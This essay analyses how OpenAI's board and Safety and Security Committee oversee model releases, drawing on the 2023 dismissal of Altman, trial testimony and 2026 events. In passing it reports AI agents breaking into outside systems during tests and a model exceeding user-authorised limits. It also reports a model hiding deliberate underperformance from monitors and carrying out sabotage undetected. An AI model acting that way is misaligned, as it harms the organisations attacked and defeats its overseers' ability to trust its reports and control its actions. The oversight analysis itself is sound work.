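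The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. In the 2025 study, none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. Redaction matters less if the assessors can also send the full text directly to the Safety and Security Committee. Its members could then compare it with the leadership's report before a release and ask the assessors about any discrepancies.

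## What AI companies' actual decisions reveal

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and its board can dismiss the chief executive. Much of the best evidence on whether directors use such powers against management comes from *Musk v. Altman*. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, tried to undo its conversion into a for-profit company. The jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The testimony is useful regardless of who deserved to win, because directors had to answer questions under oath about matters they had kept private.

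### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outside directors. On 17 November Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board.

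Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said the outside directors had asked him to put those concerns in writing. He sent the three of them a 52-page memo with screenshots, most of which came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to bury the evidence.

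So far this resembles the usual pattern, since two insiders who knew the company well prepared a case for three part-time directors who knew it less well. Sutskever admitted he had not checked some of Murati's claims with the people they concerned. The outside directors may therefore have relied on him while he relied on her, much as Centro's board relied on a committee that relied on managers.

But the outside directors had their own reasons. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports McCauley's testimony that the board lacked "a high degree of confidence" that it was properly informed. She also accused Altman of dishonesty over the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released the model without a safety review and told others it didn't need one, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra, but this is not an established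 fact. Still, directors who already distrusted Altman were probably agreeing with much of the memo rather than deferring to its author.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the firm found that the board had the right to dismiss Altman but had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to answer its concerns. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. The episode is therefore better evidence of how directors act when they doubt what management tells them than of how a board judges a dangerous model.

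### Why the dismissal lasted five days

The board told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to keep the company from falling apart. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

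Unlike the three dam experts, who need the other twelve directors to ratify their recommendation, the four directors who dismissed Altman already had a majority. They still needed to persuade employees to keep working for the company and investors to keep funding it. Neither group had a vote, and neither had seen the memo. They had seen only one sentence of what the directors knew, which made it hard to defer to the directors' knowledge.

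In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority comes from information. At OpenAI, employees gained real authority by threatening to leave, even though most of them knew less than the directors about what Altman had told the board. The remaining directors gave way to that threat when they took him back, which is submission rather than deference by the definitions used for the dam board.

A researcher who identifies deference by looking for board members who act against their own earlier views would wrongly include Sutskever. He voted to dismiss Altman, and three days later he signed the employees' letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. He had not discovered that anyone else knew more about Altman than he did, but he could see that the company might collapse.

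Directors who remember 2023 might hesitate to confront management again, but delaying a release is a much smaller matter. Few employees would resign because a model came out a month late, so a safety committee may be able to use its veto more safely than the old board could use its power of dismissal.

### The delays that Zico Kolter described under oath

In November 2025 Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, would not tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer in court. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said that twice "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information or data before its final review had also delayed a release. Nobody had pushed back, he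 said.

Delayed releases are the clearest evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives. If managers had planned to release a model in March and the committee made them wait until April, it overruled them on timing. It is less clear that the committee has ever overruled them on substance. A delay might have led to a new safeguard, or it might have given staff time to finish a report before the committee approved the same release.

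The lack of pushback may mean that managers fully accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays they could easily accept. In the second case, we still don't know who would win a real dispute. Kolter had reason to describe his committee as effective, though a false statement under oath would have been a serious risk.

We also need to know how many releases the committee reviewed. It gained the power to delay releases in September 2024, so the two formal requests came within about 20 months. If it reviewed 20 releases in that time, it formally delayed 10% of them. If it reviewed 80, it formally delayed 2.5%, the same rate at which the Israeli boards and their committees departed from the chief executive's proposal. The Israeli directors also asked for more information much more often than they changed a decision, and Kolter describes the same pattern.

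His mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee sees some material earlier. A release could then pass the final review without argument because the members had already asked their questions, and a count of final votes would leave out most of the committee's work.

### Who made the decisions of summer 2026

The table compares the dismissal and the delays with several decisions OpenAI made in 2026. "Not named" means the accounts discussed here don't identify anyone in that role.

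| Decision | Who proposed it | Who approved it | Did directors overrule management? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of Altman, November 2023 | Sutskever and the outside directors | The same four people | Yes, for five days |
| Two delayed releases, by May 2026 | Safety and Security Committee | Management complied | Probably, on timing |
| Continuing a cyber evaluation, June 2026 | Staff who responded to a warning | Not named | No evidence that they tried |
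| Pausing some training for two weeks, summer 2026 | Not named | Not named | Unknown |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not named | Not named | No evidence that they tried |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not named | Not named | Unknown |

On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the company's agents to a test of their hacking abilities, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face later that month. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI took about a week to notice the attack.

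Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Even if someone had, the important choices were all made within ten days, leaving very little time for directors with other full-time jobs. None of those choices was a release decision, and a committee that reviews every release carefully can still have no influence over earlier tests. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, but that oversight comes too late to prevent the damage.

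Afterwards OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted a large one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives these dates and describes the requirements in some detail, but it attributes every decision to "we", so it doesn't show whether the committee ordered the pause, approved it, or learned of it afterwards.

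The same document announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day of the release, doesn't mention approval by the committee or the board. If everyone followed the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the committee had a chance to object, though it may not have voted.

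The committee was also working without a fixed standard. The framework did not set out the safeguards that a Critical model needs, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, the company labeled Astra Critical before adding them. Directors can fairly easily check whether staff have met a standard written a year earlier, but they will find it much harder to judge one that the same staff are writing while preparing the release, and a director who can't judge it will probably defer.

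Later in September OpenAI decided against releasing its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said the model did not reliably stay within the limits users had authorised, or describe its work to them well enough. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on a difficult task, and Jain described a trade-off between the two qualities. The statement does not mention the committee's part in the decision.

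If managers shelved the model on their own, the committee never had to block it. The managers might have acted out of caution, or because they expected the committee to refuse. Aghion and Tirole's warning about self-censorship applies here, since a count of vetoes doesn't include models that managers withdrew early, even if they did so because of the committee.

On 9 September, before OpenAI shelved that model, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman to ask when the committee learned of the breaches, and whether the company or its board had ever rejected or failed to carry out one of the committee's recommendations. The first answer would show whether directors could have acted in time. A "no" to the second would be only weak evidence that the committee has influence, because its recommendations would also never be rejected if it proposed only what managers already wanted.

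### Releases that go around a review

Board members can defer to a subgroup only on decisions that reach the board. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell testified about Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4 in India before that board had evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she objected because she thought the companies needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

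The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was also about whether a model needed a review. If the accusation is true, the reviewers neither deferred nor objected, because nobody asked them to review the model. To find such cases, we would need to compare everything the joint board approved with everything the two companies released.

The obvious decision to examine at Anthropic is the February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy. If Anthropic followed its earlier procedure for changing the policy, Dario Amodei helped propose the rewrite and sat on the board that approved it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's advice would be the most useful document here. If the trustees objected to dropping the commitment to pause and the board dropped it anyway, the board was not deferring to them. If the board did not hear their view before it decided, the consultation was only a formality.

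Anthropic and Meta also found in 2026 that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Three companies with different boards therefore faced a similar problem in the same year and can be compared. The most useful fact about each would be the date an outside director first heard about the problem. At Meta, as at Google DeepMind, a researcher would first have to find out which directors, if any, expect to hear about such incidents.

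### Does the full board defer to its committee?

At OpenAI, the full board might defer to its safety committee, and the committee might defer to the employees who test the models. The two kinds of deference need different evidence, because a committee could question staff closely and then report to a board that accepts whatever it recommends.

In 2024, when the committee gained the power to delay releases, OpenAI said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", as Jay Peters reported in The Verge, so the other directors kept some responsibility. None of the testimony or announcements discussed here describes the full board debating a release or reversing the committee. This is equally consistent with the other directors deferring to the committee, delegating the decisions to it, or agreeing with it.

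Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, gives a small hint that he leaves safety to the for-profit company, although the nonprofit's board is supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions through the committee. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. According to Not For Private Gain, he answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". But the question was about research staff, and witnesses don't always choose their words well.

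The committee would also be difficult to outvote. The nonprofit had ten directors in early September 2026. If its four committee members voted together and the other six voted by coin toss, the four would get a majority 89% of the time. Paul Christiano's appointment that month gave the committee five of eleven board seats, if nobody else left, and raised the figure to 98%. Directors don't vote at random, but all six directors outside the committee would have to vote together to defeat it when its members agree. Altman is one of the six, so the other five would have to side with the chief executive against every director who had studied the matter.

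The committee's mandate is in a unanimous written consent, which Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish. Delaware law lets directors act without a meeting only if all of them consent, so the document's unanimity doesn't show how many directors thought hard about it. Its text could show whether the full board must approve a release after the committee does, and therefore whether the other directors have any vote on which they could defer to the committee.

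To learn how the full board behaves, we would want its minutes for each major release and a list of the papers sent to directors outside the committee, with the dates. If those directors received only a one-line notice that the committee was satisfied, they deferred or had delegated the decision. If they received the full safeguards report a week earlier and sent back questions, they were probably forming their own views. A recorded dissent would be stronger evidence of that, particularly from a director outside the committee.

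### Does the committee defer to the staff who test the models?

The committee has more reason to defer than the full board does. Peters reports that company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. In *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Lopatto and Field report Kolter's testimony that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. That was about 50 for each of the committee's four part-time members.

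Kolter's requests for data show that members don't accept every briefing as it stands, but not whether members ever disagreed with the technical conclusions. A director can request and read more data and still have no way of knowing whether the people who produced it tested the right thing.

Astra's published results illustrate the difficulty. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built tests containing decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, a model that makes no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate of nearly 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, to explain how the decoy tests related to the model's training. The revision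 also added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

A director would need to know those points before deciding how reassuring a score of zero is. If the committee saw them before the release, it was better informed than the public. If it saw only the version that OpenAI first published, it may have relied on the result more than the evaluators would have.

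Staff also choose the thresholds for concern. In one test of biological design skills, Astra had to predict how well altered virus shells would package themselves. It scored 0.528, below the 0.6 threshold that OpenAI had provisionally set after consulting internal and outside experts. If the threshold had been 0.5, Astra would have crossed it, and so would GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. Astra scored well below the threshold on the three other tests of this kind, so changing this one might not have changed the overall conclusion. But a committee that accepts both the score and the threshold leaves most of the decision to the evaluators.

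Board members would often do better to trust the evaluators on technical questions than to form their own opinions. In another test, staff read the model's working and found that some early versions had picked up a clue to the answer from the name of a computer setting, which no part-time director would have caught.

The rest of the board has less reason to defer on how much risk is acceptable. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. Measuring those rates takes specialists, but a retired general or a lawyer may be as well placed as an engineer to judge whether the remaining 8.5% is low enough for release, given the other safeguards, because that depends on who might get hurt and how badly.

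The evaluators may also all be wrong in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors when testers push it to, and can sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, so Astra may not do so unprompted. But 200 people who depend on the same monitors can all miss the same problem, and the committee they brief will then miss it too.

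An independent investigation could have given the committee another source of information. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack, but Blumenthal cites a New York Times report that OpenAI set the terms and gave them only one week of data. It would help to know whether the committee agreed to those terms or learned of them from the newspaper.

The best evidence on this relationship would be the records of a single release: the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the leaders' decision, each version of the report that the committee received, and the committee's written questions with the answers. A researcher could then see whether any question changed a safeguard, and whether the committee knew when the group and the leaders disagreed. If leaders settle such disagreements before the briefing, committee members see one recommendation and are unlikely to know that any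 expert opposed it. Notes of dissent from staff would matter as much as those from directors.

### Why a committee might rarely block a release

A committee that rarely blocks anything may be doing its job so well that employees anticipate its questions, fix the obvious problems first, and drop models that would fail. It may equally be approving releases that it doesn't understand.

Suppose two committees each consider 1,000 proposed releases. One catches 90% of unsafe models. Managers know this, so they bring it only 20 unsafe models, and it blocks 18. The other catches 10%, and managers bring it 200 unsafe models, of which it blocks 20. The two committees veto almost the same number of models, but the careful one lets through 2 unsafe models and the careless one lets through 180.

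The delays and the requests for data suggest that OpenAI's committee is careful. So does the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, if managers acted partly because they expected hard questions. However, the committee's lack of known staff, its reliance on briefings and the unexplained silence before the Hugging Face attack suggest that it is careless. On this evidence, the committee has real influence over when models come out, but nobody outside OpenAI can yet point to a case where it rejected the staff's judgement that a model was safe.

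Problems found after a release could help show which of the two readings is right. Researchers judged the American drug panels partly by how often approved drugs later needed new warnings. They could similarly count how often an AI company withdraws a model or adds safeguards because its tests missed a danger. A higher count would not necessarily mean worse decisions, because a company that monitors its models closely will also find more problems.

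Christiano's arrival offers another test. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported his appointment on 9 September, six days after Astra's release, so the committee approved or let through that model without him. The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". If the committee had been deferring to staff because its members couldn't follow the technical argument, another specialist should lead to harder questions and more changes to safeguards. The number of blocked releases might not change, since managers who expect harder questions will prepare better, as the Chinese companies seem to have done when their directors were willing to object. Comparing the committee's written questions from the six months before and after he joined would be more informative.
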